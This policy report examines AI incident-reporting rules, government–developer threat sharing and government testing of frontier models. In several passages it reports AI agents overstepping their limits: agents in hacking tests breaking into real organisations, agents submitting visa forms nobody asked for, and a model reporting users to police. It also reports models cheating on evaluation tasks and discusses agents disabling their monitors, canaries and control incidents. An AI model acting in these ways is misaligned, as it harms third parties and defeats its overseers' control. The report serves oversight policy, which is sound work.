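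Victims may be the last to learn of an incident, or may discover it in their own logs. Hugging Face detected its breach itself, but the Philadelphia police knew nothing until Anthropic called. Of the three organisations affected by the July hacking-test incidents, Anthropic could at first reach only two, and neither had noticed anything. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach and that Google took about four months to confirm one. Mitiga has an interest in stressing the danger, but the executive's advice to keep access logs for longer makes sense, because a hospital that deletes its logs after 60 days could do little with a warning on day 84.

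Other developers can also use the information. All four of Anthropic's hacking-test incidents happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test machines connected to the internet. Any lab that buys tests from an outside firm could quickly check for the same fault. Anthropic passed on this lesson in a public report, but publication is a poor way to share details of a software flaw that other companies have not yet fixed.

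### What four sets of rules require

This section compares four rules. Two are state laws that define a reportable incident the same way. The third is the EU's AI Act, which has a code of practice that developers can sign to show how they comply. The fourth is the Force's statement of October 9.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A "critical safety incident": three kinds involve actual injury, death or mass damage, and one involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation |
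| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Same definition as California's | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million for a first violation, more for later ones |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A "serious incident": death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
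| Super Intelligence Force statement | "Incidents involving their models", with no definition | "Immediately" | The affected organisations and the public in Anthropic's case; no office named for reports to government | None stated |

New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but it applies only to incidents that meet the definition. The EU code calls for the most follow-up, with an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains open and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

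The Force's statement has the widest trigger and the shortest deadline, but the weakest legal basis. Its leaders called reporting "a critical national security obligation", but Curi and colleagues observed that the statement did not make clear how the government would enforce this. Emil Michael has promised to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The government used export controls in the Mythos dispute, so companies have reason to take him seriously. But restricting a company's exports would be out of proportion to a late report about a web form, and officials would probably hesitate to do it.

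Some general laws fill part of the gap. Companies listed on the US stock market must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that hides known dangers from its customers. CNA notes that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test can still have no clear duty to disclose it if the event harms no investor or consumer and exposes no data.

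### One invented incident under all four

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, an unreleased model being tested at a large California developer breaks into the network of a company that runs appointment software for hospitals in New York and Ireland. The hospitals lose their booking system for a day, but nobody is hurt. The software company detects the intrusion but can't identify its source. On March 20, an engineer at the developer finds the model's transcript and confirms what happened.

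If all four rules applied, the news would spread in this order:

- **March 20:** The Force's statement calls for immediate disclosure. Federal officials, the software company and the public would learn that the developer's model caused the outage.
- **March 23:** New York's 72 hours end, and the state's Department of Financial Services receives a report.
- **March 25:** The EU code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, so the AI Office receives a first report. It would then get regular updates and an analysis of the cause.
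- **April 4:** California's 15 days end. The Office of Emergency Services receives the date, a short description and the reasons why the incident qualifies.

In practice, the developer might not report the incident under any of the three laws. Since nobody was hurt, the two state laws would apply only if the model had deceived its developer and shown a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it had not. In the EU, a one-day outage is serious but hardly irreversible, and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing on models that have not yet reached the market. That exemption may not cover an agent that attacks real hospitals from inside a test, but a company could still be disputing this when the five-day deadline passes.

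That leaves the Force's statement, which has no stated penalty and, by then, no clear recipient, because the Force's 120-day period will have ended a month earlier. The hospitals might never find out what happened to them. The incident-reporting duties in the three laws don't require the developer to tell the software company, so even a prompt report to New York would help the victim only if a state official passed it on.

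Now suppose the outage delays a patient's treatment and the patient is harmed. The state laws probably apply, and New York learns of the incident on March 23, 22 days after the break-in. The model did the same thing in both versions, and whether anyone was harmed was a matter of luck. A government that wants to learn how dangerous models behave would need reports of both incidents, but these laws reliably produce a report only when someone is harmed.

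### What should count as an incident

The Hugging Face breach shows how hard it is to define when developers must report events that cause no serious injury. Under the state laws, such an event is reportable only if the model deceived its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI's agents may have met the first condition, although the agents might simply have used every available means to finish the task. The second is arguably met, because the test measured hacking skill and was not meant to provoke an attack on a real company. The third is the most doubtful, since the breach did limited financial damage and injured nobody.

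On October 16, 2026, three federal agencies published a broader definition in a set of voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISSI; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that they define a control incident as an event in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator set on their task or the operator's ability to oversee them.

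An event can count as an incident even if it hurts nobody and affects no one outside the company, such as when an agent disables the monitor watching it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident. A company could still dispute the word "significant" by arguing that 20 incomplete forms that nobody processed did not amount to much.

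"Uninstructed" also excludes many events. If an attacker takes over an agent by planting hidden commands in a web page, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the event is not a control incident. This helps researchers, who need to distinguish a model that departs from its task from one that somebody has hijacked. It is less helpful in an emergency, when the victim needs a warning either way and the developer may not yet know which has happened. A reporting system for crises should probably accept both kinds of event and sort them later. Michael's assignment is broader in this respect, since it covers breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

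The agencies also define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer argues for collecting near misses because they can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident reveals what failed once. He cites the research organisation GovAI, which recommends extending reporting to near misses and encouraging early, candid reports. The EU code also provides for data on near misses, but only in reports about serious incidents.

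The main objection to near-miss reporting is that it could produce too many reports. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, found that the models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. If every attempt counted as a near miss, developers could send thousands of notices to CAISSI, which is small, and its staff might not read the one that mattered. Arnold and Llerena offer a workable solution in which only the few most severe events would need a rapid report. Companies would cover the rest in periodic reports, which the law could let them combine and anonymise.

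A broad definition can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents because it chose to search hundreds of millions of transcripts, and it was publicly rebuked when it reported them. A competitor that searched less would have had less to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only a risk assessment can trigger a report, and no rule sets a minimum standard for assessments, a company similarly gains by doing fewer of them or doing them badly. A duty to report therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor. Companies also have a legal reason to be less candid, because a detailed report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what the company knew.

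American cyber law shows how leaving definitions until later can delay incident reporting rules. In March 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which requires operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Congress left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to decide which companies and incidents the law would cover. CISA published a draft rule in April 2024 that it expected to cover more than 300,000 organisations, and many companies objected that it was too broad. The agency then missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and set a new target of May 2026, more than four years after the law passed.

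By then, people had decades of practice in dealing with cyber incidents. An AI law that left its main terms to a later rule could easily take as long. A law that fixed all its terms in advance could repeat the mistake of the state laws and miss the next incident like the one at Hugging Face. A compromise would be to write a few clear triggers into the law, such as the theft of model weights or an agent entering an outside system without permission, so that the duty to report applies from the first day, and to let an agency add more later. Arnold and Llerena also favour narrow rule-making powers of this kind, partly because some events will no longer be worth reporting once people understand them.

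### The federal process so far

In early August 2026, the White House showed companies a framework for testing new models that had no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. Participants could not scan or photograph the document and had to rely on memory. One source said the government's definition of a frontier model amounted to telling companies they would know when they were making one. By mid-October, the Force had demanded immediate disclosure and assigned Michael to design a reporting process.

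The ten practices of October 16 are the most detailed part of this work. They cover five stages, from preparation to reporting. In the last stage, companies should meet any legal duties they have, including reports to CISA, and voluntarily share information on control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. They should also tell the public what they can as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Developers of unreleased models now have two named recipients for this information, which Anthropic did not have a week earlier.

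The earlier stages may do more to shorten delays. Companies should define what each agent may do and plant canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something outside its limits. They should also keep logs that an agent cannot alter, preserve the model and test environment for investigators, and, before restarting, check that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. An alarm on any unplanned submission to a live website could have caught the first visa application in May. The practices are meant for companies that train, test or deploy agents, and according to the TechRadar article, they give little help to the organisations those agents affect.

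NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants and plans to update its standard manual on responding to cyber incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part of the update would cover attacks on AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Participants warned that AI agents may act faster than human responders, in which case even a notice sent within 72 hours would arrive after the damage was done.

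Michael's process is still unfinished. MeriTalk (2026) reported that Clayton, in an interview on October 17, cited the visa case as a reason the Force was considering mandatory reporting. According to CNA, Michael told the Force on November 12 about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. CNA added that companies had often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months late, and some only after independent researchers had found them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the Accord deadlines of December 3, none of which concerns incident reports to government.

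Congress could turn the Force's demand into law. Several bipartisan bills would require incident reports, but none had passed by late November, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. One, which its sponsor called a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", would make companies report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. This requirement would cover much of what the state laws miss.

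A narrower bill, S. 5601, would use the Pentagon's purchasing power to make AI suppliers report security risks. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it on September 29. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would cover companies with at least $100 million in Defense Department AI contracts that either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. The companies would have to tell the department within 72 hours about anything that posed an acute national security risk, and the Secretary of Defense would inform Congress within seven days. The companies would also have to report thefts, sabotage and other material threats to the security of their models.

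Tying the duty to contracts makes it easier to enforce, because a supplier that hides an incident puts its business at risk. But a developer without large Pentagon contracts would have no such duty, and the Pentagon left Anthropic out of the agreements it announced with eight companies in May. The duty would probably not cover the visa applications either, since they posed no acute risk to national security.

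Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require large developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill. Their reports would give the government a second source that does not depend on the developer's own judgement of severity. No federal law provides such a source today. The draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting. Companies would then have fewer overlapping rules to follow, but Congress could replace a duty that already exists in California with a federal one that takes years to define, as happened with CIRCIA.

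## What governments tell developers

Developers have more reason to report early if government gives them something useful in return. Trump promised such help on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gives the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect frontier AI. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint attempts to break models, help with vetting staff and better security for data centres. These measures are optional and companies cannot enforce them in court, so an agency can comply while sharing very little.

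### What a developer can use

The most urgent information is a warning that someone is about to steal or attack a model. CSET considers the leading American models vulnerable to theft by China, and expects that protecting a model in large-scale use by untrusted customers could take years. A company that knows how a thief plans to get in can block that method first. When the intelligence is too sensitive to share, agencies can still pass on what they have learned from running their own secure sites.

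Developers also need to know who is misusing their models. A developer can see repeated questions about a pathogen from one account, but an intelligence agency may know that the account belongs to a foreign laboratory. If the agency shares this, the developer can block the account, look for others like it and send the agency the questions from those accounts.

Of the information governments give developers, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is the hardest to get elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, told the White House that government has unique expertise and intelligence on these weapons. A company without that information has to guess which questions to block.

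Feedback on a developer's own reports gets less attention. A company that reports an incident wants to know whether others have seen the same thing and whether its repair worked. In July 2026, the government announced a system of this kind for software flaws, a clearing house called Gold Eagle that the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run together. Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that engineers from government and industry would confirm, rank and fix the flaws that AI models find, so that companies don't duplicate each other's work. Gold Eagle doesn't tell a developer whether its model's strange behaviour in a test matches something another lab has seen.

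### How a secret reaches an engineer

Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts messages showing that a foreign weapons programme is using a chatbot to solve a production problem. The programme buys its access through a reseller. If the agency gives the messages to the chatbot's developer and they leak, the programme will learn that someone is intercepting its messages.

The agency could brief a company employee who has a security clearance, meaning the government has investigated them and approved them to read secrets. An investigation usually takes months, so it has to happen before the crisis. Hersman expects that companies will continue to have few cleared employees, all of them US citizens. A cleared employee would learn the most, but could not tell uncleared colleagues why they should change a safeguard.

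For the most sensitive secrets, Hersman suggests one-time "read-ons", in which an official gives a person access to one secret for one purpose. This could take only hours if the government has already vetted the person. It suits an executive who has to decide that night whether to suspend a service, but not a team that needs to work on the problem for weeks.

Cleared people also need somewhere to read and discuss the material, usually a guarded, phone-free room and a network cut off from the internet. These take a long time to build but can be used quickly once they exist. Testing a model against secret data also takes a lot of computing power on such a network. In June 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) announced a cloud for secret nuclear data that it had set up with Amazon. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified environments,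 according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

A downgraded summary can reach many more people. In a "tear line" report, the analyst puts the secret version above a line and, below it, a less sensitive version that the recipient can pass on. Below the line, the analyst might write that a weapons programme is using resold accounts to ask about a certain process, without revealing how anyone knows. Engineers could build a filter from that. It is faster for the analyst to write the summary along with the original than for someone to request it later and wait for the agency that owns the source to agree. Hersman also wants secrecy levels to fall automatically after a set time, which would help companies learn from past cases but not respond to a current one.

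The fastest option is a tip-off with only basic details, such as the reseller's name and a request to look at its accounts. No one at the company needs a clearance, and staff can act within minutes. But they can't judge how good the evidence is, and they may miss accounts from another reseller because they don't know what the programme is trying to make. Blocking the accounts immediately could also alert the programme. In an emergency, the agency would probably do best to send the tip-off first, follow it with a summary the same day, and brief the few people who have to make a difficult decision.

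### How the NNSA and Anthropic built a nuclear filter

The NNSA, the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic on nuclear risks since April 2024. Its experts began by trying to get dangerous information out of the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

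After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish conversations about building nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a level of secrecy that Anthropic's team was allowed to read. The engineers used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations as a spam filter sorts email.

Anthropic says the next step, checking that the classifier worked, was harder than the engineering. The NNSA had to protect its secrets and the company had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial conversations. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial ones (the number is from FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*) and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the labels, and the two sides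 repeated the process to improve the results.

The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in real conversations. If there were about 300 prompts, only some 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless conversations could easily make no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts, yet most of its alarms in real use would be false.

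Anthropic saw false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged people who were only discussing current events. A second tool, which summarises flagged conversations and reviews them together, correctly labelled these harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. In its account, Anthropic doesn't mention catching anyone who was actually trying to build a weapon.

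Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the project security theatre. According to the institute's summary, she argues that a model not trained on nuclear secrets can't reveal any, so the classifier has nothing to protect. This is persuasive for closely held weapon designs, but less so for the danger that a model could help someone combine public facts and correct mistakes, which requires no secret training data. Anthropic's account omits what the NNSA found in its year of testing, so outsiders can't tell which danger the classifier addresses.

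The work took 16 months from the first tests to the announcement, which Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) covered on August 21. That would be too slow during a crisis, but the finished classifier can screen conversations as they happen. Anthropic also said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA.

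A separate dispute then put the partnership at risk. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department had begun reviewing all its Anthropic contracts. On June 12, the government restored Anthropic's status as a contractor, as Poulson reported in *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*, and forced the company to take down Mythos.

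The June memorandum could cause similar interruptions because it requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies may make exceptions for purposes such as sharing threat intelligence, but for no more than a year. It would be safer to keep warnings separate from commercial contracts, because a government in a dispute with a developer still needs to tell it if someone is stealing its model.

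### What cyber defence has already tried

Companies in cyber-defence programmes have long complained that they hand over details of attacks and get back warnings that are late, vague or already public. The complaint is hard to check because companies can't see which warnings an agency withholds. Agencies have reasons to withhold them, because they could lose a source if a warning leaked, and officials who stay silent are seldom blamed for an attack.

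CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 to plan and share information with companies. In January 2025 it added a playbook for AI, with one checklist for attacks in progress and another for new vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025). Checklists make reports faster to write and easier to compare, but they don't ensure that an agency will reply.

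The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center offers companies technical help as well as warnings. The Washington Times (2024) describes a case in which the NSA bought a vulnerable device for its own experts to examine while it worked with four companies to reduce the threat. Such help may be more useful to a developer than a secret briefing because the developer's engineers can use the result immediately.

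Cooperation also depends on people knowing each other. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Exercise VEIL STORM I* recommended more joint exercises and better-chosen go-betweens after an exercise with police and companies at Europol, the EU's police agency. It cites an IBM finding that ransomware victims who worked with the police had costs nearly $1 million lower on average. Part of that difference may arise because firms that call the police are also better prepared.

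By June 2026, CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. The Super Intelligence Force then started without the agency (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Experts warned that the Force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators as a result (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). In May, some operators had already formed an alliance to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis (Geller, 2026, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*). A government that neglects its official channel to operators may have to coordinate with several private groups.

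### Four proposed channels

Four proposals would create a permanent channel between governments and frontier AI developers. Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center would be a standing office where government and company staff combine their information on threats. An AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) would be an industry body for exchanging threat information, like those that banks and power companies have. CSET favours a single contact point built from existing organisations. The Frontier Security Institute, an affiliate of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, presents itself as an independent clearing house between developers and the government.

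| Channel | Staff | Members | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Threat Fusion Center | A core of cleared experts, with company and agency staff on temporary assignment | Intelligence agencies, CAISSI and frontier developers; allies later | No use of the data to punish companies; no identifiable user logs; oversight fixed in law |
| AI ISAC | Undecided; existing ISACs usually have their own analysts | AI companies, with links to government and infrastructure operators | Undecided; members of existing ISACs usually choose what to share |
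| Single contact point | Existing staff at a Commerce Department body and the Frontier Model Forum | Forum members and national security agencies | Sensitive reports go only to agencies equipped to protect them |
| Independent clearing house | The institute's own staff and partners | Frontier labs, the Pentagon, intelligence agencies, Congress and allied institutions | Staff combine findings and remove company names |

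Only the fusion centre is designed to carry classified information in both directions. In the example of the foreign weapons programme, its staff could check the intercepted messages against the developer's record of suspicious prompts. Hersman would begin with biological threats, because cyber defence already has channels for unclassified information and biology has none. Companies and government would share control of the centre, so that neither side could use it only to collect information from the other.

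Staff would be hard to find. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) describes the government's AI teams as small and overextended, with most American AI security experts working elsewhere. The June memorandum orders a reserve of outside AI experts, who could fill some posts. Export-control law is another obstacle, because labs can face civil or criminal penalties for passing on weapons-related findings and are safer not reporting them. Hersman thinks Congress may have to change that law. The promise not to punish companies would also be harder to keep once the centre learned that a developer had hidden a serious incident.

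An ISAC could reach far more companies, since most of its warnings would not be secret. In 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan called for one. Cybersecurity Dive later reported that a draft plan was circulating among agencies, but CISA's Nick Andersen could give no date for the new body. He wanted to get the design right so that companies would not feel they needed to set up a parallel group. A long wait could lead them to do so anyway, because the Frontier Model Forum already shares information about threats and vulnerabilities among its members, as its head, Meserole (2026), told Congress. Hersman objects that ISACs deal with cyber incidents and flaws and are not equipped for classified threats. A related proposal would designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as its lead agency. According to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), this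 would give the industry access to more federal services.

CSET's contact point would be the quickest to set up. The Frontier Model Forum would speak for the companies, and either CAISSI or the Bureau of Industry and Security would receive sensitive reports for the government and pass them to the right agency. The bureau seems a poor choice because companies would be confiding in an office that administers and helps enforce export controls, which the government used against Anthropic in June 2026. CAISSI has better relations with the labs but little power over other agencies. According to Horizon's survey, the NSA decides which models count as frontier models, the Treasury leads on software flaws and the Energy Department's laboratories hold the nuclear expertise. A contact point would need authority to make these agencies respond, or it could only forward reports to them. In *Defense Against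 the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) wanted a stronger version, a lead institution that could work inside the companies, draw on data that only governments have and protect the companies' intellectual property.

The Forum would also not represent every important developer. Its March 2025 membership list did not include xAI, which has since signed the White House Accord, and a new lab could become important before joining.

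The Frontier Security Institute bases its case on three problems: competition law discourages labs from sharing findings, no lab wants to speak publicly about a rival's model, and government lacks the technical depth to keep up. Its claim that labs "cannot legally" exchange findings is too strong. Forum members already share some, and Hersman points out that American competition authorities said in 2014 that well-designed sharing of cyber information need not break the law. A neutral body could still help spot patterns across companies.

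It would be less useful in an emergency because the institute removes information about whose model is involved, which officials would need. An outside body also can't declassify a government secret. The institute is independent of the labs but not of the AI industry as a whole, since it works on testing models for military use with Scale AI, a company that sells AI services to the Pentagon.

These channels could work together, and Hersman intends her centre to complement the others. A sensible order would be to give CAISSI the authority of a contact point now, use an ISAC for warnings that many companies need, and build a small fusion centre for the few threats that require secret information. The risk is that a developer with an urgent problem has four numbers to call. One should be the default, and whoever answers it should have to alert the others.

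### Who gets the secrets

A company that receives classified information from the government gains a commercial advantage as well as safety, because it can build better safeguards than its rivals and tell customers that the government helped. A small developer with no cleared staff gets neither benefit, even though its model may be easier for thieves and terrorists to use. The companies' foreign employees are also at a disadvantage, because the most important safety jobs may come to require a clearance they can't get.

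Secret standards add to the imbalance. The government has classified the standards for its voluntary cyber tests of new models, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers that haven't seen the standards must guess how to prepare. The White House also declined to name the companies in Gold Eagle, so outsiders can't check whether it left out a competitor or a critic.

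The civil liberties objection is that an agency could use tips to get information about people that it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. If the agency names some accounts, the developer will probably read those users' conversations and may report what it finds. Some of those users will be innocent, like the ones Anthropic's classifier flagged for discussing the news.

Close cooperation can also make defensive work harder to distinguish from offensive work. Poulson cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA, which was starting to use Mythos for cyberattacks. The NSA told *The Washington Times* in 2024 that its collaboration centre plays no part in offensive operations. Users abroad may doubt such assurances if the same company helps with both defence and attack.

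Proponents reply that strict rules can limit these harms. Hersman would keep her centre out of foreign spying and domestic policing, and let companies share suspicious patterns and prompts but not identifiable user logs. She models it on the National Counterterrorism Center because the law sets out that center's oversight and protections for Americans' data. The nuclear classifier shows that governments and developers can sometimes avoid exchanging private data. That method works for testing a filter, but finding a particular spy requires someone to look at a real account.

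On fairness, proponents can point to Anthropic's offer to share its approach and to the security advice that agencies could give every developer without revealing a source. CSET argues that it is often better to publish even fairly sensitive information, because civil society can then respond and other countries have less reason for suspicion. Some secrets will still go to only a few companies, since each extra reader makes a leak more likely. Agencies could at least publish the criteria for joining, the names of the members and the number of user accounts they ask companies to examine each year, none of which would expose a source.

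## How governments check developers' claims

Officials who receive an incident report have to decide whether to believe it. Suppose a developer tells the government that one of its models has escaped from a test but is too poor at attacking industrial equipment to threaten power stations. Officials have a few hours to decide whether utilities should disconnect their control systems. If government staff have already tested the model, they can compare the claim with their own results. Otherwise they depend on the developer's account, as the players in RAND's European exercises did.

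A developer's account of an incident can be wrong even if the developer is honest. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites a 2023 breach in which Chinese state-backed hackers got into US government email accounts through Microsoft's cloud. That September, Microsoft published an explanation that gave the wrong cause. A company knows its own systems best, but its engineers may still be guessing at the cause early in an incident.

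Developers that disclose problems can look worse than rivals that stay silent, as Anthropic did after its October reports. Egan and colleagues describe an earlier case from 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model often tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists if testers encouraged it to take initiative. Critics attacked the company, although later tests found that other leading models sometimes did the same. Comparisons between developers would be fairer if an outside body tested every model in the same way.

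### What a check requires

Testers need access to the model, and after an incident they need the exact version that caused it. They also need the record of what the model did. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, said testers used to look only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. He warned that they could miss a huge mistake made along the way.

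Testers should have a version with the safeguards removed as well as the normal one. If a model refuses to discuss a pathogen, testers learn little about how much it could help someone make a weapon. The Next Web reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, so that its staff can look for dangerous biological knowledge, automated hacking and agent behaviour that would be hard to control. These tests also suggest what a thief could do with stolen weights. Testers use the normal version to check whether the safeguards work. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both said that government testers had helped them find weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks.

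Running a large model through thousands of tasks takes a lot of computing power. Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, said CAISI had neither the staff nor the computing power of the big technology companies for rigorous testing. For tests that use secret data, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that CAISI could own classified computers or get access to them through formal agreements with other agencies or commercial providers.

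The people who write and mark those secret tests need security clearances and knowledge of weapons, disease or hacking. Most of them work for other agencies, so routine tests can wait until they are free, but the government would need them quickly if a model escaped. It therefore has to settle beforehand who will come at short notice, who will pay them and which computers they will use.

Testing a model before release makes a later emergency easier to handle, because the testers have already set up access, know whom to ask at the company, and have a baseline for judging whether the model is behaving unusually.

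### From two agreements to five

CAISI opened in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements to let it test their models before release. xAI also signed an agreement under President Biden, and Google had a general policy of working with governments, but Egan and colleagues found that neither company explicitly mentioned sharing information with the government in the documents published with its latest models.

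Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026 made these gaps more urgent. Anthropic announced in April that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It had already found thousands of serious ones, some decades old. Governments, banks and utilities worried about what would happen when others had such a tool. Anthropic already had a testing agreement, so the larger worry was that a developer without one could reach the same level.

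On May 5, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI test their models before release and study them afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

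The agreements have no basis in statute, and any of the five companies can withdraw at any time. The five did not include Meta, which Egan and colleagues count among the five leading American labs. Even so, a government is better placed in an emergency if it has worked with five developers rather than two.

### The process under the June 2026 order

Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House abruptly postponed signing an executive order on frontier models in late May, after inviting AI executives to the ceremony. Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2. The main change cut the government's preview of new models from 90 days to 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An early draft would have made the review mandatory.

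The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. The decision rests on a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, of the model's hacking ability.
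3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who use the early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses would not qualify. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements, which cover national security and public safety more broadly. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role in designing the order's process.

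Choosing partners jointly could help defenders repair their systems before attackers get a similar model, but it also lets officials favour some companies. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the administration could use such powers against companies it is in conflict with. His concern was reasonable, because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in their dispute over military use.

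The administration finished the detailed framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the framework was not classified, although the tests behind it were, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people familiar with the plans who said that those companies and Meta had not yet seen the details on the day of the briefing. The companies may have seen a draft but not the final version.

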